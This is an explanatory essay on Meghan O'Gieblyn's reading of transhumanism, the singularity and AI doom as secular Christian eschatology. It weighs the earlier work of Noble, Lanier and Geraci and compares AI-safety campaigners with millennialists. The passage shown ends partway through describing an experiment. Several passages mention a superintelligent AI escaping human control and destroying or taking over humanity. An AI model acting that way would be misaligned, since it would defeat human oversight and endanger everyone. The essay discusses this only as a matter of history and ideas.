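# Meghan O'Gieblyn on the singularity and AI apocalypse as secular eschatology

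## Christian end-times belief and the first religious readings of AI, 1997 to 2010

Meghan O'Gieblyn is an American essayist, an advice columnist at *Wired* and the author of *God, Human, Animal, Machine*, a book on technology and religion. She grew up in a fundamentalist Christian home and studied theology at the Moody Bible Institute, but left after two years, during a crisis of faith. A friend later gave her *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts that people will merge with their computers and stop dying. The book captivated her, and she only slowly noticed how much it resembled the beliefs she had given up. She argues that the hope for such a merger and the fear that AI will end humanity both repeat Christian beliefs about the end of the world, without God. In *The Religious Foundations of Transhumanism* (2024), a podcast interview from The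 Nation, she calls Kurzweil's book "a work of secular eschatology". Other writers had read AI in religious terms before her, and their arguments differ in ways that matter for judging hers.

### How Christians have expected the world to end

Eschatology is a doctrine of how history ends and what becomes of the dead and the living. A secular eschatology is such a doctrine without God. Much Christian eschatology is also apocalyptic, meaning believers expect the present world to collapse soon and a perfected one to replace it. Its main source is the Book of Revelation, which foretells a thousand-year reign of Christ called the millennium.

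Christians disagree about whether Christ will return before or after the millennium. Premillennialists believe the world will get worse, whatever people do, until Christ returns and the kingdom on earth begins. Postmillennialists believe people can improve the world until it becomes that kingdom, after which Christ will return, so feeding the poor or curing disease helps bring the end nearer. O'Gieblyn finds the postmillennial view in the Social Gospel movement, whose members tried to practice Christian teaching through social reform. She dates the split among American Christians to about the turn of the twentieth century and thinks the world wars deepened it.

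O'Gieblyn's college taught premillennial dispensationalism, which holds that God divides history into eras, called dispensations, that lead to a final redemption, and that he reveals himself differently in each. In the usual telling, Christ first takes believers up to heaven in the Rapture. A period of catastrophe, the tribulation, then falls on everyone left behind. The dead rise, and the saved live forever in glorified bodies. O'Gieblyn's family counted themselves among the elect, the people God has chosen to save, and she grew up expecting all this to start at any moment.

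### Transhumanism, the singularity and existential risk

Transhumanism is the movement to overcome human limits, including death, through technology. In her interview with The Nation, O'Gieblyn describes its beginnings among technology workers on the American West Coast in the 1980s and 1990s, who used mailing lists to discuss nanotechnology and freezing bodies. One of the movement's central hopes is mind uploading, the proposed transfer of a person's mental pattern from the brain to a computer. This hope depends on the philosophical premise that a person *is* the pattern, whatever material carries it. Anyone who rejects that premise will see an upload as a copy of someone who has died.

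The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence outgrows human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Kurzweil predicts it by extrapolating from Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles about every two years. He treats Moore's law as one case of a wider "Law of Accelerating Returns" that also covers biological evolution and human culture. In his version, people merge with the machines.

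Others expect an AI system much more capable than its makers to escape their control and destroy them. This is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Many people have shared this fear, and more than 30,000 signed an open letter demanding a pause in AI development, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). O'Gieblyn likens the fear to premillennialism and Kurzweil's optimism to postmillennialism.

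### A thousand years of technology as salvation

Someone who calls AI a religion may mean that an idea about AI came historically from a religious one, or that it has the same structure as a religious one, whatever its origin. The first is a claim of descent and needs historical evidence, such as who read whom and where a word came from. The second is a claim of likeness and requires only comparing the texts. Likeness does not establish descent, because people everywhere fear death and could arrive at similar hopes on their own. A forecast that came from a religious idea, or resembles one, could still come true.

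In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argues that technology and Christianity grew up together in the West, and that engineers still work within religious expectations whether or not they go to church. In his introduction, which The Frailest Thing's *The Religion of Technology* (2011) quotes at length, he says he means the title "literally and historically." He is making a claim of descent, and he sets aside the analogy that technology resembles a religion, with its own clergy and articles of faith.

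In *The Religion of Technology*, Noble traces the Western drive to invent to two early beliefs, that the apocalypse was near and that growing knowledge would recover what humanity lost in Eden. According to Felix Stalder's review, the book's argument starts in the ninth century, when the philosopher John Scotus Erigena taught that the mechanical arts could restore part of the godlike knowledge that Adam lost in the Fall. Christians had sought God by withdrawing from the world, and Erigena gave them a reason to work on it. Noble then follows the idea through medieval brotherhoods, Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton to the American colonies, where settlers set out to build paradise. He ends with nuclear weapons, spaceflight, artificial intelligence and genetic engineering.

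Noble's chapter on AI, "The Immortal Mind", covers George Boole, Alan Turing, Marvin Minsky and the roboticist Hans Moravec. According to The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*, Noble found that many of the field's leading figures wanted a disembodied, godlike intelligence, partly as a step towards their own immortality. Moravec argued that a mind able to run on a computer could have backups, and that "with enough dispersed copies, our permanent death would be unlikely". Daniel Crevier, who wrote a history of AI, appealed openly to the "Judeo-Christian tradition" in arguing that a mind might survive death on a mechanical support. Noble thinks this religious inheritance does harm. He argues that these technologies fail to meet basic human needs because their makers were trying to escape mortal needs altogether.

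The most damaging reply came from Michael Barnes, a professor of religious studies, in Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles' "The Religion of Technology"*. Barnes suspects that Noble has reversed cause and effect. He argues that people in any culture want better tools, and that in a Christian culture they had to show that their tools were godly or face suspicion of magic. The horse collar, the spread of windmills and new ways of making glass all came before Joachim of Fiore, the twelfth-century monk who taught that knowledge would increase as the end approached. Barnes is a little unfair in treating Joachim as Noble's first major case, since the book starts with Erigena. But Scialabba's much friendlier review, *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*, also allows that the horse collar and the iron plough may have come first and changed the theology.

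Barnes also questions whether Noble's examples are representative. Noble quotes astronauts and biologists who linked their work to their faith but never shows what share of their colleagues did the same. The chapter on AI has the same weakness, since a dozen famous enthusiasts are poor evidence about a whole profession. But Barnes's own theory fits the twentieth century badly. He concludes that in less religious times people will stop justifying technology on religious-sounding grounds, yet Moravec wrote about immortality when he had no need to placate religious authorities or win over a pious public.

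Stalder complains that Noble treats all strands of Christianity as equal and ignores even the difference between Protestants and Catholics. That limits Noble's usefulness for an argument like O'Gieblyn's. The hope Noble describes, that people will work their way back to perfection, has much in common with postmillennialism but does little to explain the belief that the world is past saving.

### What the belief does to people and to software

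Unlike Noble, who studied engineers from outside, the computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier (2000) wrote *One Half a Manifesto* as one of them. He found that many of his friends and colleagues believed in some version of an imminent doom. He calls their outlook "cybernetic totalism" and breaks it into six beliefs. The first five are that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality; that people are nothing more than such patterns; that subjective experience is either unreal or unimportant; that something like Darwin's theory explains all creativity and culture; and that Moore's law will improve the quality of information systems as well as their speed. The sixth, which builds on the other five and which Lanier calls an eschatology, is that computers will soon master biology and matter, perhaps around 2020, and that being human will then be impossible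 or unrecognisable.

Part of his answer is technical. He argues that hardware gets faster every year but software does not improve to match, because it "breaks before it bends" and because many problems grow faster than the processors that must solve them. In 2000 his computer needed all night to index its files, though a far less powerful laptop had indexed its own in an hour ten years earlier. He saw no evidence that people could write a program able to design its own successors. This was a reasonable view of software in 2000, but programs that write working code have since made it much weaker.

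The rest of Lanier's case does not depend on how good the software is. Turing had proposed that if a judge cannot tell a computer from a person in conversation, we should credit the computer with intelligence. Lanier points out that the judge may also fail because the human has become less intelligent, which he thinks happens daily. His example is Americans who borrow money they do not need because a crude credit-rating program rewards them for it. He writes that "we make ourselves stupid in order to make the computer software seem smart". He also says that engineers who are waiting for intelligent machines put up with bad programs in the meantime, and he blames this patience for the features in Microsoft Word that wrongly guess what the user meant to type. He argues that treating technology as autonomous lets people escape responsibility for what they do with it: "There is no difference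 between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility." Like his opponents, he expects large and sudden changes from technology, but he insists that particular people will bring them about.

Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* and accepted at least one of the six objections, the defence of subjective experience. The transhumanist Sandberg (2000) went further in a mailing-list message, *Re: "Cybernetic Totalism?"*, agreeing to some extent with the attack on unconsidered "technological eschatology" and admitting he had written some of the "badly thought out fluff" himself.

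Ten years later Lanier made the charge more bluntly in "The First Church of Robotics", an opinion piece for the *New York Times*. The Frailest Thing's *Jaron Lanier on the Religion of Singularity* (2010) reproduces the central passage. Lanier writes that computer scientists are as frightened of death as anyone else, and he thinks this explains the appeal of Singularity University, a Californian institution that Kurzweil helped to found. In the story he says is told there, the internet one day comes to life as a superintelligent AI and takes over the world. Some believers think it will kill us, others that it will digitise us so that we live for ever. Lanier thus treats the hope and the dread as two endings of the same story, years before O'Gieblyn did. He concludes that "what we are seeing is a new religion, expressed through an engineering culture". He fears it will damage the idea of a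 person, and The Kurzweil Library's *The First Church of Robotics* (2010) quotes his warning that "we think of people more and more as computers". He wants engineers to keep their religious ideas out of their work.

He was no less critical in a 2014 conversation excerpted in Afflictor's *AI Is A Re-creation Of Some Of The Traditional Ideas About Religion*, where he compares superintelligence to a superstitious idea of God, an entity that runs the world and deserves terrified awe. He says organised religions have often taken power from ordinary people in the name of a deity's needs, when the real beneficiary was a priesthood. He sees the same thing happening with AI.

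Lanier compares beliefs about AI to religion and offers a psychological explanation for the likeness. He thinks technologists who reject the old superstitions build new versions of them out of the same fears, but he does not trace any religious ideas from churches to laboratories. The Frailest Thing's *Jaron Lanier Wants to Secularize AI* objects, with Noble in mind, that the "new religion" is considerably older than Lanier supposes.

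### Robotics books beside ancient apocalypses

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared the AI literature closely with apocalyptic religious texts, which neither Noble nor Lanier had done. He had chosen robots as a dissertation topic largely because he thought they were cool. He recalls in *Apocalyptic AI and the Stories Technology Tells with Robert Geraci*, an episode of the podcast Hunger for Wholeness, that the roboticists' writings turned out to be "the most religious things I had read".

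Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identifies three elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the present world, the desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He then looks for each element in popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and a few others. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, spells out the matches. Ancient writers, including Paul and the writer of Revelation, felt trapped in a world where evil makes good people suffer. Moravec and Kurzweil feel trapped in bodies that learn slowly, forget quickly and die, and Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death. God's kingdom corresponds to a virtual world of intelligent machines, and the glorified body to an uploaded mind. Both men also suggest that future computers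 could simulate the dead well enough to bring them back, which corresponds to the resurrection. The modern books, like the ancient texts, treat the outcome as fixed in advance, though by evolution rather than by God.

The match is close, but Geraci acknowledges that it does not hold for everyone on his list. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for example, expects people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains.

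Geraci also tried to find out whether roboticists believed these ideas. At Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed the subject before. Older staff had often read Moravec's *Mind Children*, and quite a few graduate students knew the ideas from science fiction. Moravec had retired and declined to meet, saying he was too busy making it happen to talk about it. In a survey that Geraci promoted through the website robots.net and elsewhere, 30 percent of robotics hobbyists had read at least one of the books. The respondents chose whether to take part, and the figure doesn't show how many believed what they read. Geraci accepts that most Western robotics does not and cannot depend on these promises.

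Geraci thinks the salvation themes matter more for prestige and money, because they give the books cultural authority. The US National Science Foundation sponsored conferences where speakers took mind uploading seriously, and one organiser, a programme director at the foundation, belonged to a group working to make uploading happen. Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003, and Geraci credits advocacy by Kurzweil "and others" with a doubling of federal spending in the field. Singularity University opened on a NASA campus with money from Google and drew more than 1,200 applicants for its first 40 places.

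These cases show that people with budgets were listening, but not that the promise of immortality persuaded them to fund nanotechnology, because there were also plenty of ordinary commercial arguments for it. Geraci's evidence from *IEEE Spectrum*, a leading engineering magazine, is even weaker. He treats its 2008 special report on the singularity as proof of the idea's growing standing, although by his own account most of the contributors thought the singularity was very distant or impossible.

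Geraci claims that belief in uploading and transcendent machines both resembles Christian end-times belief and descends from it. His evidence for the resemblance, which he calls "close structural and ideological parallels", is strong. His best support for the claim of descent, that such belief is "the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs", is a comparison with Japan. He argues that Buddhist and Shinto traditions there allow objects to be sacred, that priests have blessed factory robots, and that popular books on robotics are not driven by the hope of leaving the body behind. If religious surroundings shape what people expect of robots, Christian surroundings plausibly shaped what Moravec and Kurzweil expected. However, two countries are a small sample, and Geraci himself asks for considerably more data. The computing scholar Syed Mustafa Ali (2019) has since objected that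 the account leaves out race and colonialism, which also separate the West from other places.

Geraci is vaguer than Noble about how Christian ideas reached the futurists. Looking back in the Hunger for Wholeness interview, he says that Moravec, who was not a Christian, used biblical allusions on purpose. He also says that Christian thought so permeates American public life that the futurists were "just kind of absorbing" it. This explanation is plausible, but it would apply equally well to almost any idea an American had in the twentieth century.

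## O'Gieblyn on the singularity as a resurrection story, 2017 to 2021

Geraci showed how closely the futurists' books match ancient apocalypses, but he said little about how the ideas travelled from one to the other. O'Gieblyn tries to supply that history. She first set it out in "Ghost in the Cloud", an essay in the spring 2017 issue of the magazine *n+1*. A shorter version, "God in the Machine", ran in the *Guardian* that April, and the Oxford Martin School has reposted it. She returned to the subject in *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021). Her main claim is that transhumanism is "an outgrowth of Christian eschatology", although most transhumanists want their philosophy to be rooted in modern rationalism. The Marginalian's *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2023) quotes the passage where she says this.

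### What a former believer recognised

O'Gieblyn read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 2006, a few years after she left Bible school, while she was working nights as a cocktail waitress in Chicago. She was mourning God less than the story that all of history led to a final redemption. Her teachers had told her that she lived in the "Dispensation of Grace", the last era before Christ's kingdom. Kurzweil similarly divides evolution into six epochs and puts the present in the fifth. He promises bodies that never decay, minds "resurrected" on supercomputers, and an Earth remade as a paradise, all of which were familiar to her. But he supported his predictions with Moore's law, so believing them did not feel like faith.

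O'Gieblyn's life story matters here because she offers her own reaction as evidence. She calls her interest in Kurzweil "a kind of transference" that let her keep worrying at the theological problems she had supposedly left behind. This helps explain why transhumanism attracts people who have lost a religion, but does little to explain why a programmer raised without one would believe in it. She also admits that she once got out her old study Bible and searched the prophets for signs of the cybernetic revolution, because she had begun to suspect that they had foretold transhumanism. Someone in that frame of mind will find likenesses almost anywhere, so her comparison depends heavily on the historical links.

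### From Dante to the Extropians

O'Gieblyn begins with the verb *trasumanar*, roughly "to pass beyond the human", which Dante coined in the *Paradiso* to describe what happens to him as he rises into heaven. Henry Francis Cary's 1814 English translation has "transhuman change". O'Gieblyn reads the passage as being about the resurrection of the dead. She told Mattyasovszky in *Immersed in Another Consciousness* that finding the etymology "clarified a lot of things".

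The history of the word "transhuman" is solid, but O'Gieblyn's reading of Dante's passage is open to doubt. Dante compares his change to that of Glaucus, a fisherman in Ovid who eats a herb and becomes a sea god. The general resurrection also has yet to happen in the poem. Nor does O'Gieblyn show that anyone who later used the word took it from Cary.

Her next three figures are Christians who thought people could bring about the resurrection themselves. Roger Bacon, a thirteenth-century friar, tried to make an elixir of life that would mimic the effects of the resurrection described in Paul's letters. In the late nineteenth century Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian Orthodox ascetic, concluded from Darwin that humans could direct their own evolution and use it to raise the dead, "a task not of miracle but of knowledge and common labour". Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist,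 proposed in 1949 that a global network of machines would let human minds merge, until they broke through space and time and joined God at what he called the Omega Point.

These cases show that the idea of resurrection by technology existed within Christianity well before anyone built a computer, but not that each thinker got it from the one before. O'Gieblyn names nobody who passed Bacon's project on to Fedorov. She writes that Teilhard carried Fedorov's theory into the twentieth century, but doesn't indicate that Teilhard had read Fedorov.

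The link from Teilhard to Julian Huxley is the best documented, because it connects a religious idea to a named secular thinker at a known date. Huxley, a British biologist, eugenicist and secular humanist, was a close friend of Teilhard and developed many of Teilhard's ideas. In a 1951 lecture he proposed a nonreligious version of them, which he called "Transhumanism", the "idea of humanity attempting to overcome its limitations". But Huxley may have owed Teilhard less than this suggests. In his introduction to the English edition of Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man* (1959), he recalled that when they met in 1946, they found they had been following parallel paths since their twenties.

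The line of influence weakens again with the Extropians, the name first used by the San Francisco technology workers who started the present movement. O'Gieblyn notes that transhumanists acknowledge Fedorov and Teilhard as forerunners, but a movement can choose its forerunners after it has formed its ideas. Few would dispute the last step, in which Kurzweil brought the Extropians' ideas to a wide audience, but both he and the Extropians were secular.

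O'Gieblyn also traces Kurzweil's singularity directly to Teilhard, calling the Omega Point "an obvious precursor". She infers this from the resemblance, but the case of the physicist Frank Tipler suggests that such an inference can mislead. In *The Physics of Immortality*, Tipler argued that everyone who has ever lived will return as digital information at the end of the universe, which he called the Omega Point. Despite the similarity to Teilhard, the theologian Mark Edwards (2025), in *The Fathers, Computers and Us*, finds that Tipler took "only the name" from him.

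### The same person, raised or uploaded

O'Gieblyn's most detailed comparison is about personal identity. Kurzweil thinks that if a computer ran a perfect record of someone's mind, the result would be that person. He calls himself a "patternist" and describes consciousness as "a pattern of matter and energy that persists over time". He compares a person to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which keeps its shape although the water is always changing. Other transhumanists insist on keeping the body and tend to prefer freezing it or adding machinery to it. The philosopher Eric Steinhart defends uploading but still wants it to count as physical, as "the intensification of the flesh".

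Early Christians argued over a similar question. Their scriptures promised that the dead would rise, but bodies rot, sink at sea, or end up inside animals and other people. In *An Interview with Wired's Spiritual Advisor Meghan O'Gieblyn*, O'Gieblyn explained to Wenger that Tertullian and Origen kept asking whether a reassembled corpse would be the same person, with the same memories. Another question was whether God would have to restore all the hair and fingernails a person had lost in her lifetime. Gregory of Nyssa suggested that the soul stays attached to the scattered particles of its body and can put them back together on the last day.

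In the third century, Origen gave the answer closest to Kurzweil's. We know it partly from his opponent Methodius, who reports it in *From the Discourse on the Resurrection* in order to refute it. Origen held that the body's matter is constantly wearing out and being replaced, and that only its form (*eidos* in Greek), by which we recognise someone, stays the same. What rises is therefore this form, stamped on a new, spiritual body, and not the old flesh. With "computer" in place of "spiritual body", this is more or less patternism, and according to Shortform's *PDF Summary*, O'Gieblyn's book credits Origen with proposing it first.

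The match has two problems. The first is that Methodius may have misrepresented Origen. Heide (2018), in *σῶμα ψυχικόν, σῶμα πνευματικόν*, argues from Origen's own *On First Principles* that Origen expected God to transform our present bodies rather than exchange them for others. Origen writes there that we ought to live in "no other bodies but our own". If Heide is right, the matter persists and its qualities change, which is nearly the reverse of moving a mind to new hardware. Even so, the hostile version persisted. *Tell Me What Shall Arise* describes how the fourth-century heresy hunter Epiphanius accused Egyptian monks of expecting a different flesh to rise, "another in its place".

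The other problem is that Origen believed in souls. According to Mark Edwards, Origen thought the form passes to the soul after death, so the soul carries the person through to the resurrection. Kurzweil has only the pattern, and patterns can be copied. If a computer starts running someone's pattern while she is still alive, there are two candidates for being her, and they can't both be her. Origen didn't have this worry, since God would presumably raise each person once. O'Gieblyn sees the difficulty for uploading, and told Wenger that a perfect copy might talk and act like the original with "nothing going on between the ears", while the original would be dead. She concludes that transhumanists are working towards a replacement for humanity, whatever they say about perfecting it.

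O'Gieblyn finds it ironic that they debate all this "as though they were the first to consider" it. That is unfair to Tipler at least, who quotes the theologian Karl Barth and claims that his own theory fulfils Origen's prophecy of universal restoration. The shared puzzle is also weak evidence that one set of ideas came from the other, because anyone who thinks a person can outlast her present matter has to explain what makes the later person the same one. A much nearer possible source for Kurzweil is Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines). In 1950 he compared people to whirlpools in a river, then wrote that "we are not stuff that abides, but patterns that perpetuate themselves", a line The Marginalian quotes.

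### The programmer and the black box

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, suggested in "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?" (2003) that our descendants might be running our world on their computers. O'Gieblyn believed this for a while, but she told WNYC Studios' *Salvation Through Technology?* that she now sees it as "a form of creationism", with the programmers in God's place. Bostrom also wrote that the programmers would be "like gods" to us. The idea allows for an afterlife too, because they could run a dead person again in another simulation or bring them into the real world.

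She overstates Bostrom's conclusion, however. In the *Guardian* essay she says he argued that we "likely" live in a simulation, but he argued only that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run such simulations, almost none of those that can do so want to, or we are almost certainly living in one. His reasoning also differs from a traditional argument for a creator, because it rests on the number of simulated people rather than on how well designed the world looks. If simulated people vastly outnumber the rest, any given person is probably simulated.

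The book's comparison between advanced AI and the Calvinist God goes back to what drove O'Gieblyn out of Bible school. Her professors taught that God decides whom he will save before they are born. When she objected that this was unjust, they told her that God's ways were higher than hers, which is roughly what God tells Job from the whirlwind. In The Millions' *Through the Human Lens* (2021), she contrasts this God with the one she grew up with, whose justice a human conscience could recognise. She says the idea of a God whose morality might strike us as alien dates from the late Middle Ages.

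When people began to ask why courts, hospitals and banks should trust deep-learning systems whose conclusions even their designers couldn't explain, defenders replied that the systems had far more data and could understand the world in ways people cannot. O'Gieblyn heard her professors' answer again in that reply. Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, had suggested in 2008 that scientists could stop asking why if they had enough data. RealClearBooks' *Observer Effect* (2023) describes the result as a new predestination, dictated by "the Machine" and as inscrutable as the old one.

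This is a claim of likeness, so it doesn't matter whether any engineer has read Calvin. It works well as a warning about deference but is weaker as an account of the systems, because people can check an algorithm's predictions against what happens and stop using it if it fails, an option Job didn't have. But checking is harder when a prediction helps cause the outcome it predicts. Shortform gives an example from the book's discussion of free will. If software predicts that a man will commit a crime, the police may watch him more closely, which makes him more likely to get a criminal record.

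### The singularity without the resurrection

"God in the Machine" leaves out the two people most responsible for the idea of a singularity in AI. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined a machine that could outdo any human at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In 1993 the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge built on Good's argument in his paper "The Coming Technological Singularity". He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and listed human extinction among the possible consequences.

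Neither argument involves resurrection. Good's depends on a premise about what machines can do, which one can accept or reject without any view on Christianity. O'Gieblyn nevertheless uses Good's phrase when she writes that Teilhard expected the merging of minds to lead to "an intelligence explosion". Teilhard, a priest writing in 1949, therefore seems to anticipate Kurzweil partly because her paraphrase uses words that Good made famous sixteen years later.

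The secular line has some religion in it too. Vinge ends his paper by endorsing the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes when it passes beyond our comprehension. Good's argument also accounts for only part of what Kurzweil promises. It gives no reason to expect that anyone now alive will become immortal, or that the dead will come back. O'Gieblyn's parallels are closest for these two promises, so her claim of descent is much more plausible for uploading than for superintelligence.

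Transhumanists have their own account of where even those promises came from. Bostrom, in "A History of Transhumanist Thought" (2005), mentions the search for immortality in the epic of Gilgamesh but finds the movement's roots in the rational humanism of the Renaissance and the Enlightenment. One of his examples is the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher who speculated that medicine might extend human life indefinitely. Both Gilgamesh and Condorcet are awkward for O'Gieblyn, because the epic long predates Christianity and Condorcet was hostile to the Church. But Bostrom also lists Giovanni Pico della Mirandola, whom O'Gieblyn mentions to Wenger as an influence on the movement. Pico believed that people could climb higher than the angels and closer to God, so the humanist ancestry is partly religious too.

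O'Gieblyn could reply that the Enlightenment was itself an heir of Christian eschatology. In the same interview she says that the modern idea of progress owes a lot to Christians' expectation of an end to history, and that it isn't innate, since the ancient Greeks saw history as largely circular. She may be right. But if believing in progress is enough to make someone an heir of Christian eschatology, then so is nearly every modern reformer, economist and engineer, and we learn little about transhumanists in particular by calling them heirs.

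### Kurzweil's letter and the book's readers

In a letter about religion that Mattyasovszky quotes from the book, Kurzweil told O'Gieblyn that the difference between "so-called atheists" and believers in God is "a matter of the choice of metaphor". He doesn't seem to have taken her essay as an attack, since his website, The Kurzweil Library, reprints part of it in *God in the Machine*. O'Gieblyn took his answer seriously and wondered whether Christian thought, science and technology might all be "a singular historical quest" that each era describes through its own analogies.

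That thought fits badly with her claim that transhumanism descends from Christianity. If Christians and transhumanists are both expressing the same longing in the language of their time, neither needs to have got it from the other. She doesn't reconcile the two ideas. Kurzweil's answer doesn't fit his own case very well either. O'Gieblyn opens "Ghost in the Cloud" with him in a storage unit near his home in Massachusetts, among boxes of his dead father's letters, photographs and financial papers. He hopes that AI will one day use them, with DNA samples, to bring his father back. He means this literally, and O'Gieblyn told Mattyasovszky that in religion we call people who refuse to acknowledge metaphors literalists or fundamentalists.

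Religious readers liked the comparison but drew different lessons from it. Peterson (2017), writing as a Christian in *Transhumanism*, thought O'Gieblyn was right about the hope but that transhumanists were looking for it in the wrong place, because people cannot save themselves. Christian transhumanists were delighted. O'Gieblyn had interviewed Christopher Benek, a Florida pastor who chaired their association, for her essay, and he told her that "technology has a role in the process of redemption". Redding (2017), in *Meghan O'Gieblyn loses her faith, discovers Christian Transhumanism*, described her as on a "strange, winding path back to Christianity". The essay hardly supports that, since she left the meeting struck by her own desperation and calls her ten years of dreaming about a postbiological future "a modern pantomime of redemption".

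The book's secular reviewers didn't challenge her history either. *The Point* praised her ambivalence and preferred it to "sweeping critiques of tech as a new religion", which make transhumanism look outlandish without explaining its appeal. Art Edwards (2021), in *All the Eternal Questions*, accepted the parallels and asked what a digital heaven would be like. He wondered whether Apple and Google would run rival singularities and compete for his soul, and whether people who write computer viruses would get in. He argued that if uploaded people keep anything like their present minds, we have no reason to expect a utopia, and if they don't, "the thing uploaded isn't really us".

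## O'Gieblyn on AI doom and longtermism, 2022 to 2026

While writing *God, Human, Animal, Machine* around 2019 and 2020, O'Gieblyn worried that Kurzweil's ideas were out of date and wondered who still believed them. A few years later she began to hear about longtermism, the view that improving the far future is one of the leading moral priorities of the present. It seemed to her to be the same ideas under another name, held by much the same people. Meanwhile, OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and arguments over whether AI would save humanity or kill it had moved from mailing lists into newspapers.

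She said most about those arguments in her April 2024 interview with Paris Marx in The Nation. Her claims there are much less developed than her account of transhumanism. She discusses no particular argument for existential risk, and she offers several of her comparisons only as how things feel to her. Still, she extends her reading in the interview from the hope of immortality to the fear of extinction.

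### Optimists and doomers as millennialists

O'Gieblyn says techno-optimists such as Kurzweil remind her of postmillennialists because they believe, or "at least pay lip service" to believing, that technology will relieve suffering and improve life on earth. People who worry about existential risk remind her of the pessimistic premillennialists she grew up with.

How well this works depends on the feature compared. The campaigners in the table are people like Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban on building superintelligent AI.

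| | Premillennialists | AI-safety campaigners | Postmillennialists | Techno-optimists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What causes the end? | God's judgement | A superintelligent AI that people build | People living out the Gospel | Accelerating technology |
| Can people avert it? | No | Yes, by not building the AI | They can hasten or delay it | No, in Kurzweil's version |
| Who is saved? | The elect | Everyone or no one | Society at large | Those who merge with machines |
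| What duty follows? | Honour God and rescue souls | Stop the building | Help the poor, cure disease | Build, and share data |

The optimists fit the comparison fairly well, though Kurzweil is more fatalistic than the Christians he resembles. The Social Gospel reformers thought they had to do the work themselves, whereas Kurzweil expects accelerating returns to continue whatever anyone does.

The campaigners fit evangelical eschatology poorly. According to Konstantinou, in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, Yudkowsky puts the odds of doom at 99.5 per cent, but he and Soares also think a ban could prevent it. Soares compares humanity to people in a car heading for a cliff. Dwight L. Moody, the evangelist who founded O'Gieblyn's college, described a wrecked ship, and said God had given him a lifeboat and told him to save all he could. Moody wasn't trying to repair the ship, whereas Soares wants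 to stop the car, and nobody in his story can jump out of it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) defines the "extinction doctrine" in similar terms, as the expectation that humanity will lose control of superintelligent AI and then die out or lose its power for good. Neither outcome leaves room for an elect, a chosen group who would be saved.

Russell Johnson, who teaches religious studies at the University of Chicago, thinks the two groups are closer than this. In Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, he points out that both kinds of prophecy are conditional. Believers escape if they keep the faith, and humanity escapes if engineers align AI with human values. He is right, but a premillennialist who repents saves only herself and the world still ends, whereas a successful ban would prevent the end. Johnson mentions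 the prophet Jonah in passing, and Jonah fits the campaigners' case better than anything in Revelation because his warning helped prevent the disaster he predicted. He told the people of Nineveh that their city would fall in forty days, they repented, and God spared it.

Some campaigners do sound like O'Gieblyn's family at times. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was obviously not going to solve the problem of aligning AI "or even try very hard". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) opens with that post. But MIRI has since asked governments to act. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), which compares how groups imagine AI, finds that MIRI treats AI as something people can still reshape or reject.

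The pairing also omits two other doctrines that Amadori and colleagues list, neither of which has an obvious millennial counterpart. One is that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will overpower everyone else. The other is that AI will take over much human work without ending or remaking civilisation.

O'Gieblyn calls the technological stories the "crudest, most fundamentalist version" of eschatology. She is more sympathetic to a Christianity that finds value in human limits, since Christ took human form and shared in human suffering. Her interest was serious enough that in her late thirties she met a priest in secret to discuss becoming a Catholic, as she told Carrigan (2026) in *Author Interview*. But her example of this gentler tradition is the Social Gospel, which is also her example of postmillennialism, so these Christians end up in the same category as the techno-optimists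 she contrasts them with.

### Whether talk of the end crowds out present harms

O'Gieblyn adds that the two worldviews "really feed off of one another" and at times keep people from discussing the harm that AI already does. Some history supports the first claim. Konstantinou recounts that Shane Legg, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, began to take superintelligence seriously after hearing Yudkowsky give a talk. Yudkowsky later introduced Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis to the financier Peter Thiel, who put in $2.25 million and became the company's first major investor. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has quipped that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to speed up the technology he fears.

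The second part is a claim about attention. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a version of it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in subject. Across the three studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

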